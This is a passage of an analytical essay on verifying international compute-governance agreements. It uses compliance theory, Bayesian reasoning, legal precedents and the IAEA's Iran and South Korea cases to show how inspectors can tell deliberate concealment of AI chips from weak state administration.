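# Telling concealment from weak enforcement in compute governance

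## Two explanations for the same breach

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. An international agreement might require states to register their AI chips, give notice of large computations and let foreign inspectors check both. Some states would break these rules. A breach can come from weak administration, when a government lacks the staff, money, laws or control to prevent it, or from someone's decision to break the rule and hide it. The two often look the same to outsiders.

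Suppose a member state has registered 60,000 AI chips. Inspectors spend three weeks reading serial numbers in its data centres and find 51,000. The ministry that keeps the register explains that operators moved equipment between sites, scrapped failed units and sold others, while four clerks tried to track the changes in a spreadsheet. That may be true, but an agency of the same state may instead have taken 9,000 chips to an undeclared building. Inspectors would count 51,000 chips in either case, so they need other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as how officials respond to requests for the transfer papers, whether the register's other errors tend to overcount or undercount chips, and which chip models are missing.

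### What the inspectors count

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models require, and data centres hold thousands of them. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

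An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the 9,000 missing chips are H100s and do useful work at 40 percent of that rate, together they perform $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP a second and reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 32 days. If the invented agreement requires notice of any run above that size, the missing chips could finish an unreported one roughly every month.

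Would-be regulators are drawn to compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas large computations need big installations that others can detect and measure. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The brief describes one scheme under discussion, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and firms that rent out compute would confirm the notice before granting access. Such a formal report, whether of chips, sites or training runs, is called a declaration.

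Inspectors can check some declarations more easily than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, says in its *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements that inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost at once, given access. Establishing what the chips did is harder, because most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. Inspectors would need to examine activity logs, repeat computations on trusted machines, or measure power use and network traffic. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, though they probably could after five years of serious effort. An early agreement would therefore rely on chip counts and paperwork, where honest mistakes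 are hardest to tell from hidden chips.

### The managerial view and its critics

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave the best-known argument for treating a breach as unintended. They hold that states seldom violate a treaty on purpose, and that most apparent violations have other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether a burnt-out chip still counts as registered stock. Economies also take time to change, so an assessment made early in a treaty's life misleads. And many governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. Any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because it only has to restrain itself, but to comply with a treaty on sulphur dioxide it must restrain power stations and motorists, which takes legislation, regulators, technical judgement and money. A chip register is like the sulphur treaty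 wherever private firms own the chips, because the government must then regulate those firms.

Their clearest example of incapacity concerns reporting. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their annual consumption of these chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

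Chayes and Chayes adopt, as a background assumption, that states have a general propensity to comply with treaties. They say nobody can measure how often states comply, and they make the assumption because it helps people who want to make treaties work better. Their work therefore doesn't give an inspector a figure for how often missing chips turn out to be an accident.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They imagine a school-board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals chose easier music, and she should have controlled for difficulty. States likewise tend to choose treaties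 they can keep. A treaty's difficulty is its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In a simple model, two states with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. In the worked example, a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. These numbers depend on the assumed payoffs and on how much the states value the future, but the conclusion that deeper agreements need heavier penalties depends much less on those assumptions.

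Most of the emissions cuts associated with the Montreal Protocol came before ratification, so the treaty required little that producers were not already prepared to do, and governments had little reason to lie about their figures. Where treaties demanded more, Downs and his co-authors find breaches that a lack of capacity does not explain. For example, under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

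The paper presents such cases as counterexamples and says they are not typical, so the enforcement side has no base rate either. Its argument does limit how far we can generalize from the good record of undemanding treaties. A cap on training runs would require states to give up something that, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, major powers increasingly treat as a national security priority. Under such a cap, 9,000 missing chips deserve less benefit of the doubt than a late ozone report did. If the agreement only requires registration, there is less to gain by hiding chips, and the clerks' story is easier to believe.

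### Assistance or penalties

The two explanations call for different remedies. On the managerial view, the other members should settle what the text means, send money and experts, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. On the enforcement view, they should impose a penalty at least as large as the violator's gain. If the clerks lost track of the chips, the state needs scanners, auditors and a law that makes operators report every transfer, and a trade sanction would provide none of these. If an agency hid the chips, the new scanners will record only the 51,000 that the agency was willing to show.

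Mistaking concealment for incapacity gives the violator time. By the arithmetic above, a year's grace to repair the register would be long enough for eleven undeclared training runs. The mistake may also encourage a more serious violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the Soviet Union and the United States to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border. Whether this complied with the treaty was arguable, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had contributed to that decision, though this was speculation.

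The opposite mistake, treating weak enforcement as concealment, penalises a government for being poor or disorganised. Sanctions are costly and hard to mobilise, and they can provoke retaliation that does more damage than the breach. They also discourage other members from voluntarily reporting their own shortfalls, and a register depends on those reports. A government that thinks the accusation unjust may also restrict inspectors' access, which makes it look guilty.

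Some measures make sense under either diagnosis, such as an immediate recount or access to purchase records. Assistance and penalties can also work together. Oil tanker operators ignored limits on discharges at sea for decades, but complied almost perfectly with a later rule requiring separate ballast tanks. Downs and colleagues credit both easier checking and a real sanction, since a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing the operator some $20,000 a day. The other members still eventually have to decide whether a state needs help to comply or a penalty to deter it.

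### Who broke the rule

"Noncompliance" is a word about states, because states sign treaties. It covers at least four situations.

The state may be unable to police its own territory, which is a capacity failure. The governments that could not compile their ozone figures are an example. In the invented case, data-centre operators sell chips without telling anyone, and no official has the authority or the staff to ask.

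Private actors may evade a state that is trying to enforce its rules. When inspectors examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found that it had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were among the countries Chayes and Chayes presumed most willing and able to control such exports. The equivalent for chips is diversion, in which a trading company uses forged papers to move them to a prohibited buyer or country.

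Officials may know of the breach and be able to act on it, but choose to tolerate it. International fisheries commissions faced this problem for years. The main violators were often developed countries, which could have afforded to monitor catches but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' fleets ignored the limits. A ministry might likewise tolerate breaches by a national AI champion.

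Or the state may direct the breach itself, as the Soviet Union did at Krasnoyarsk. Even then, only part of the government may be responsible. Governments contain both agencies that opposed the treaty and agencies that negotiated it, and a ministry can sign a false declaration in good faith because another part of the government lied to it.

Concealment, meaning deliberate action to keep a breach from being found, does not correspond neatly to these four. The smuggler with forged papers conceals a great deal, but his government is innocent. At Krasnoyarsk, the two governments argued for years about a radar that both knew was there. Moscow falsely claimed that it tracked objects in space, and eventually withdrew the claim. Proof that somebody hid the 9,000 chips would therefore rule out the spreadsheet story but not settle whether to penalise the state, help it catch a smuggler, or press it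 to act on what it already knows.

### Four signatures

A signature, in the sense used here, is an observable pattern that is more likely under concealment than under capacity failure. How much more likely is a matter of likelihood ratios, and no signature amounts to proof. There are four candidates:

- Obstruction: officials delay, restrict or turn away inspectors, above all at the places where the missing items could be.
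- Errors that favour the violator: the mistakes in a declaration nearly all understate what the state has or does, whereas careless clerks also make mistakes in the other direction.
- Unusual skill: the hiding shows more competence than the same state brings to its ordinary administration.
- Clustering: the breaches gather at the chips or training runs with the greatest strategic value instead of spreading across everything the rules cover.

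No compute treaty has yet produced a record on which to test the two explanations. As of November 2026, no international agreement requiring states to report training runs appears to be in force. The closest recent step is the arrangement Washington and Beijing announced in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time, and note that AI firms do not currently give their governments the information even the incident channel would need. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump declared in November that he opposed "any form of globalist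 regulation" of the technology.

The evidence on the four signatures therefore comes from arms control, trade, sport and export controls, where officials have long had to tell cheating from disorder. Applying it to compute requires some care, because the main traces of a finished training run are logs and model files, which the operator can delete. Enriched uranium, by contrast, leaves particles that an inspector can swab from a wall, and a banned drug can stay in an athlete's blood.

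## From a pattern to a judgement about intent

Suppose the inspectors who found 9,000 chips missing then spend a day waiting outside a locked warehouse. The delay looks bad, and they need to decide how far it should move them towards a finding of concealment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest to use in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Write $C$ for concealment, $F$ for capacity failure alone and $E$ for the pattern the inspectors saw. Then

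$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

The inspectors start from their prior odds, $P(C)/P(F)$, which are the odds they gave concealment against capacity failure before the delay. They multiply these by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the delay given concealment divided by its probability given capacity failure alone.

A pattern is evidence of concealment only if it is more likely under concealment than under disorganisation. Suppose 90 percent of concealing states would keep inspectors waiting for a day. If 90 percent of disorganised states would too, because nobody can find the key or the official with authority to use it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the delay is not evidence either way. If only 45 percent of disorganised states would, the ratio is 2, so a delay doubles the odds of concealment. In that case, 10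 percent of concealing states and 55 percent of disorganised states would admit inspectors promptly, so prompt admission divides the odds of concealment by 5.5.

In an invented example with all four signatures, the inspectors start at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. They give obstruction a likelihood ratio of 2, errors that favour the violator 4 (a statistical test of the register might supply this figure), unusual skill 2, and clustering 3. The odds rise to 1 to 2, then 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. No single pattern would have taken the inspectors above 50 percent.

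### Patterns with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the patterns are independent within each explanation. For example, among states that merely administer badly, those that obstruct inspectors must be no more likely than the others to show lopsided errors.

That assumption often fails. Some governments are secretive about everything, so they turn inspectors away by habit and leave things out of their declarations. They may also entrust their best chips to the security services, which are more competent than the rest of the state and more reluctant to report what they hold. Inspectors could then see all four patterns in a country with no hidden training run.

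Suppose two patterns each appear in 80 percent of concealing states and 40 percent of badly administered ones. If the patterns are independent within each group, both appear in 64 percent of concealing states and 16 percent of badly administered ones, so the pair has a likelihood ratio of 4. If secrecy instead causes both, so that any state with one has the other, the pair appears in 80 percent and 40 percent, the ratio is 2, and the second pattern adds no evidence to the first.

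In the larger example, if general secrecy lies behind all four patterns, together they might multiply the odds by only 6 instead of 48. The final odds would then be 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. Iraq before 2003 is the standard cautionary example, because many of the apparent signs that it was hiding weapons had a common source other than a weapons stockpile.

Dependence between patterns can also strengthen the evidence for concealment. The disorder that makes officials slow usually makes them clumsy too, so a weak state would seldom combine chaotic paperwork with expert hiding. If inspectors found both, the combined likelihood ratio might be higher than the product of the separate ratios. Whether dependence strengthens or weakens the evidence, inspectors have to estimate what each new pattern adds given the ones they have already counted.

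### When to accuse

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let $p$ be the probability of concealment, $A$ the cost of a false accusation and $M$ the cost of missing a real case, and assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Accusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If a false accusation is three times as bad as missing real concealment, a government should accuse only when it puts the probability of concealment above 75 percent. Two governments may agree about the prior, the harm of each error and the weight of each pattern on its own, and still decide differently. One that treats the four patterns as independent gets 92 percent and accuses, while one that traces them to a common cause gets 60 percent and doesn't.

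The threshold depends on the stakes and on what the government proposes to do. If a missed training run would do as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold falls to 50 percent and the weaker case is enough. If an unnecessary follow-up inspection does a tenth as much harm as failing to make a necessary one, the threshold for that inspection is about 9 percent. This is below the 20 percent the inspectors started with, so they should inspect again long before anyone makes an accusation.

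A technical calculation can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, Daley (2026) describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

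### The Corfu Channel

Courts have also had to infer what a government knew from what happened on its territory. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel the Royal Navy had earlier swept and found clear. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, its minesweepers cut 22 recently laid moored mines there. Albania denied knowing about them.

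The International Court of Justice considered several accusations of varying gravity in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered no real evidence, and Albania replied that it had no navy. Britain's main case was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions. The judges held that such a grave charge required more certainty than this evidence provided, and they never established who laid the mines.

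Britain succeeded on a lesser claim, that Albania must have known. The judges refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act on its territory, and left the burden of proof on Britain. But they said that a state may have to explain such an act and cannot simply plead ignorance. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, they also allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

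Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. The country had watched the strait closely and fired towards British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested strongly about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania did not set up an inquiry into the explosions, although Greece did so immediately.

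The other body of evidence concerned what Albanian lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts had a blacked-out motor vessel pass a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. The test was meant to estimate how likely it was that Albania had stayed ignorant, and its result didn't depend on whether the government was habitually secretive. The two bodies of evidence were not wholly independent, though, because the experts assumed a normal lookout and the judges relied on Albania's own statements that it had posted one.

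The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania had known of the mines and had not warned the ships. Judge Zoričić disagreed, partly because he thought it difficult to infer anything from the attitude of a new government with no experience of international practice. In Bayesian terms, he gave the clumsy telegrams and the missing inquiry a likelihood ratio close to 1. He also objected that the judges knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather that night.

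The judgment suggests dividing an accusation about chips into parts. Inspectors may never learn who ordered the removal of 9,000 chips, but they may be able to show that the government knew where the chips went, which would establish that it tolerated the removal. As a counterpart to the night-time boat trial, they could test whether the electricity supplier could have overlooked a building full of running chips.

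The judges put no number on reasonable doubt. If it meant a threshold of 95 percent, a case that began with a 20 percent probability of concealment would need evidence 76 times as likely under concealment as under weak enforcement. The 92 percent in the invented example would fall short.

### Unwilling or unable

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide and other grave crimes, has separate tests for intent and capacity. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, the court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. According to an ICC paper on this principle, the exception includes states that only purport to act.

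The judges test for unwillingness by looking for proceedings meant to shield the accused, unjustified delay, or a lack of independence or impartiality. Delay or bias counts only if, in the circumstances, it is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice, so a slow trial in a country where all trials are slow would prove little. The judges test for inability by asking whether the national judicial system has wholly or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, so that the state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise carry out its proceedings.

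Inspectors of a chip register could examine capacity directly by checking how many clerks the ministry actually employs, what powers those clerks have and how well the ministry keeps its other registers. The answers would help them estimate how often a lack of capacity alone would produce what they found, the half of the likelihood ratio that accusers tend to neglect.

The ICC can take a case if a state is either unwilling or unable to prosecute, so its judges need not always decide which is true. Members of a compute agreement would need to decide between concealment and weak enforcement, because the two call for different remedies. Both may also be present at once, since a government can take advantage of its own chaotic register to conceal compute.

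### Withheld and destroyed evidence

A tribunal draws an adverse inference when it assumes that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have damaged that party's case. How much weight the inference should have depends on how often an innocent party would also have withheld or destroyed the evidence.

The issue arose at Corfu, this time with Britain as the accused. Albania claimed that the British squadron had been on a political mission, with orders to observe Albanian coastal defences. One commander's report referred to naval orders, and the International Court of Justice asked to see them. Britain refused, pleading naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The judges drew no adverse inference from the refusal. They looked instead at what the ships had done, and noted that none reacted with force even after two had struck mines.

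The same judges had counted Albania's silence about the minefield against it. The two silences differ because a navy keeps its orders secret whether or not they are incriminating, while it is harder to think of an innocent reason for a government not to investigate mines 500 metres off its own coast.

States that have done no illegal training would often still have a reason to withhold computing records. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that a monitor could learn from it how quickly a state can mobilise its compute. A refusal to hand over the logs of a military cluster is therefore weak evidence of an illegal training run.

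Deleted logs also need careful interpretation. An operator that erases its logs every thirty days may only be saving storage, but one that changes its schedule the day after inspectors ask for the logs gives stronger reason to suspect concealment. An agreement can make deletion better evidence of concealment by requiring operators to keep logs for, say, two years. Fewer innocent operators would then have missing records, so the likelihood ratio for a gap would rise.

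### What an exporter knows

American export law also covers people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning others. BIS advises exporters to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper buyer, use or destination.

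NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a recent use of this definition. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China, made up of a guilty plea and a BIS settlement. The settlement depended on what the company had reason to know, not just what it actually knew. According to NYU, this wording has been in the export rules since 1996 and in American law on foreign bribery since 1988, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents.

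Conscious disregard differs from incompetence because an exporter has to notice a fact before he can choose to ignore it. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge, based on what a sensible exporter would have realised, but the current definition does not include it. Such a standard may make firms more careful, but it would be a poor test of intent because it would catch careless exporters as well as dishonest ones. The current definition does not fully separate the two either, because it lists "reason to know" as a form of knowledge.

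Export Law Blog points out that the definition also does not explain when a company, as distinct from one of its employees, knows something. This problem is worse for states. A security agency may know where the chips are when the ministry that signed the declaration does not, so an agreement needs a rule for deciding whether the state knew.

Sometimes regulators can avoid the question of intent. A chip rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts exports to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. The licence requirement depends on the exporter's knowledge. As the National Law Review (2026) explains, an exporter faces a red flag if a data centre "cannot or will not" supply enough information about its customers, and must resolve it before going ahead. Treating inability and refusal alike is reasonable before a sale, when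 a false alarm usually just delays a shipment, but it would be much harder to defend as a basis for sanctions on a government.

### Priors and rivalry

A government accused by this method could object that the prior merely restates rivalry. Its enemies start out suspicious, its friends start out trusting, and the formula turns both attitudes into numbers. The objection has some force, as these invented priors show:

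| Prior probability of concealment | After evidence worth 6 | After evidence worth 48 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 percent (an ally) | 24 percent | 72 percent |
| 20 percent (the inspectors) | 60 percent | 92 percent |
| 60 percent (a rival) | 90 percent | 99 percent |

With a threshold of 75 percent, the rival accuses on the weaker evidence and the ally holds back even on the stronger.

A prior can rest on better grounds than hostility, such as the state's past record and how much it would gain by cheating. Downs and his co-authors would expect that gain to be greater under a demanding treaty. But a government must then avoid counting the same fact twice. If it starts at 60 percent because the state obstructed inspectors last month, it cannot also multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio for that obstruction.

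A better reply is for inspectors to publish what they found and how strong they think the evidence is, and to leave the prior to each government. They might report that the patterns are together about six times as probable under concealment as under capacity failure, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. A government that began with a 20 percent probability of concealment could then update to between 43 and 75 percent. The rival could still allege concealment, but it would have to admit that most of its confidence came from its own prior. Daley proposes a similar arrangement for sensitive technical assessments, in which a jointly trusted panel would protect its methods but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. He concedes that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel.

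The likelihood ratios are also judgements, because no one has a large sample of badly run chip registers from which to calculate how often innocent states delay inspectors. Rivalry can distort these judgements. Daley recounts that in the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban stressed how well a cheat might muffle an explosion in an underground cavity, while supporters stressed how hard that would be. His suggested safeguards include agreeing on the threat models before testing and having others replicate the results. Inspectors could set a range of likelihood ratios for each pattern before they visit any country, so that a day's delay at the gate counts the same in an allied country as in a hostile one, unless they can point to a difference in capacity.

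## Obstruction of inspectors

Inspectors looking for 9,000 missing chips depend on their host at every stage. They need visas, an escort, someone to unlock the server hall, the transfer papers and access to the engineer who signed them. A badly run government can fail to provide any of these, and a government that is hiding chips can easily fake the same failure. Inspectors can more easily tell the two apart by comparing the host's conduct across sites and over several visits.

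| Step | Host short of staff or order | Host hiding chips |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Replies late about every site | Replies promptly about most sites and raises a legal objection to one |
| Entry | Sends escorts who lack keys or authority, wherever inspectors go | Opens most gates at once and finds no key for one building |
| Counting or sampling | Has no scanner, so lets inspectors count for themselves | Offers its own count and bars inspectors from reading serial numbers in some rooms |
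| Records | Has gaps in every year and department | Has good files, except for the months in question, or supplies retyped copies |
| Interviews | Produces staff who know little and contradict one another | Produces staff with identical accounts, while the one who ran the project is away |
| Follow-up | Improves when others send equipment or clerks | Accepts the equipment and finds a new reason for delay |

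A host that is hiding chips and one that is merely disorganised can both delay inspectors, so where a delay happens is more informative than the fact that it happened. Suppose inspectors record in advance that a certain warehouse is the most likely hiding place, then visit ten sites, including the warehouse, and have to wait a day at exactly one. If the host is merely disorganised and its delays are random, there is a 10 percent chance that the delay is at the warehouse. A host with chips in the warehouse would nearly always delay them there, so a delay at the warehouse has a likelihood ratio of almost 10 in favour of concealment. The ratio is lower if the warehouse belongs to the army, which might keep foreigners waiting at any of its buildings.

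Timing can also be revealing. A disorganised host loses papers and moves equipment all year round, whereas a host that is hiding something has a motive to do so just after inspectors ask to see them. Alterations to a building before a visit may be ordinary maintenance, but new floors and rewired racks cost money, and a ministry that has said it lacks funds should have to explain why it spent money on them.

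Offering help comes closest to an experiment, because it removes a possible innocent cause of the obstruction. Inspectors can wait for a locksmith if nobody can find the key, and other members can pay for ten more clerks if four cannot keep up with the register. A host that lacked only the means to comply should then improve. If delays shrink at nine sites but persist at the warehouse, a shortage of clerks was probably not the cause there. However, the offer must be one an honest government could accept, and few would let foreign clerks work inside a defence ministry.

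### Iran, 2002 and 2003

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and do not divert it. In August 2002 the media reported that Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) describes what followed, and its August and November reports with the same title cover later developments. The agency's director general asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002 and arranged a visit for October, but it did not take place until February 2003, when Iran declared two uranium enrichment plants there for the first time. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, in a bomb.

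The agency also asked about the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran acknowledged that it had made parts there for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but said it had never tested them with nuclear material. The agency asked to visit and to swab surfaces for uranium particles. Iran at first declined, saying it would have to allow this only under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' rights and that Iran had not joined. Iran had a legal point, since the IAEA accepted that it did not have to declare a factory for centrifuge parts. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation also gave a practical reason. He said that if Iran gave way over a non-nuclear site, "tomorrow 10 other locations may be named", as quoted in Electricity Forum's *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*.

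Iran then granted access in stages. In March it let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept them out of one building, saying that it was used for storage and that no keys were available. In May they saw the whole site. In July Iran again refused to let them take samples. When it agreed in August, inspectors noticed considerable modifications to the premises since March. Officials said they were converting a storage facility into a laboratory, and the IAEA's August report warned that the work might make the sampling less accurate. The samples nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

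During the months when Iran was refusing samples at Kalaye, it let inspectors take them at many places in the Natanz pilot plant. A shortage of keys or escorts doesn't explain that difference, but Iran's legal argument partly does, because Natanz was by then a declared nuclear site and Kalaye was not. The selective refusal is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears, and weaker than the rebuilding at Kalaye.

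The timing at Lashkar Ab'ad, a laser laboratory outside Tehran, is also suspicious. The agency asked about the site in May 2003. Iran refused a visit in July but allowed one in August, when inspectors saw no activities directly related to enrichment. Iran later admitted that it had enriched uranium there with lasers until early that year, and had dismantled the equipment in May and moved it into storage. The agency gives only the month for both the question and the dismantling, so the dismantling may have come first. Iran also closed a second site to inspectors in July, and that site turned out to be used mainly for agricultural research, so a refusal does not always protect something incriminating.

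Iran's account changed as the evidence did:

- In February officials dated the centrifuge programme from 1997 and said it relied on published information. The agency's experts recognised an early European design and judged that Iran could not have got so far without testing the machines on uranium gas. In August officials moved the start back to 1985 and said that a foreign intermediary had supplied drawings.
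- Inspectors found that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas were missing from two cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer heat, then admitted in October that it had used the gas in the Kalaye tests.
- In early October officials said they had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges. By the end of the month they had shown them to inspectors.

Governments with poor records also revise their accounts, but a government correcting its own files would sometimes find a mistake before the inspectors did. The IAEA's November report concluded that Iran's "policy of concealment continued until last month", and that its information had been slow to arrive and contradictory. The agency had not established why Iran hid its activities, and the report said there was no evidence to date that the undeclared work belonged to a weapons programme.

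After Iran announced a policy of full disclosure in October, it gave inspectors unrestricted access to every location they asked to visit and let them interview the man who had run the centrifuge research. Detailed technical reports were still unavailable, so he showed them his personal notebooks. The change took three weeks, too little time for Iran's bureaucracy to have improved, which is good evidence that the earlier delays were largely a matter of choice.

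### South Korea in 2004

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they had produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was 77 percent uranium-235. The government said it had discovered the experiments in June 2004. Inspectors arrived a week after the declaration, and over the following months they examined records, took samples, interviewed scientists and sealed the dismantled equipment.

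South Korea had been much less open before that. It refused the agency's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it allowed a visit but no sampling, and still said that the laser programme had used no nuclear material. Another experiment, in 1982, had separated plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Inspectors found traces of it in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the work only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding. Even the August declaration left out some uranium processing, which inspectors then uncovered.

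In both countries, the government was reluctant to open a building where undeclared enrichment had taken place. It is less clear that the South Korean government was hiding the work. Officials said that only the president of the research institute had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. If so, the institute concealed the work from the state as well as from inspectors, and the officials who turned down the visits may not have known what the building had been used for. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that South Korea tightened its controls on nuclear material and arranged special training for its atomic scientists, which fits that explanation.

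The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, discussed the case that November. The Board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and made no formal finding of noncompliance.

### Were allies judged more gently?

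Critics thought South Korea had benefited from being an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complains that the IAEA did not give South Korea "even a slap on the wrist" while it investigated Iran indefinitely. The article claims that South Korea had admitted to every kind of violation found in Iran up to 2003, and compares the 3.5 kilograms of uranium in South Korea's laser experiments with the 8 kilograms in Iran's.

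That comparison leaves out another 22 kilograms that the IAEA listed for laser work at Lashkar Ab'ad. It also leaves out that Iran had spent 18 years developing centrifuges and was building a plant for more than 50,000 of them. The agency reported nothing of that kind in South Korea.

Goldschmidt (2009), the IAEA's former head of safeguards, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that failures to declare nuclear material must count as noncompliance if they lasted a long time or were deliberately concealed. He calls the decision on South Korea an unfortunate precedent and says its motives were at least partly political. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, finds that every noncompliance case has been politically controversial and considers this inevitable because the governments on the Board have different interests.

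Iran also benefited from cooperating, at least for a time. Goldschmidt explains that the Board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council in November 2003 mainly because Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. The Board found Iran in noncompliance only in September 2005, and it never made such a finding against South Korea.

Some of the difference may reflect reasonable prior expectations. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that most analysts had expected South Korea to follow the rules strictly because it gained so much from a clean record. That would justify a lower prior probability of concealment for South Korea, but it wouldn't justify treating a refused visit as weaker evidence.

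Libya's case suggests a fairer procedure. In 2004 the Board declared Libya noncompliant, reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended it for putting matters right. Members of a compute agreement could likewise record a breach by an ally without having to punish it.

### Secrets worth more than the agreement

An honest government may also turn inspectors away because what they see could threaten its security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also help the rival plan an attack, recruit spies or organise a coup. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

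Without inspections, the two can sustain a deal only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

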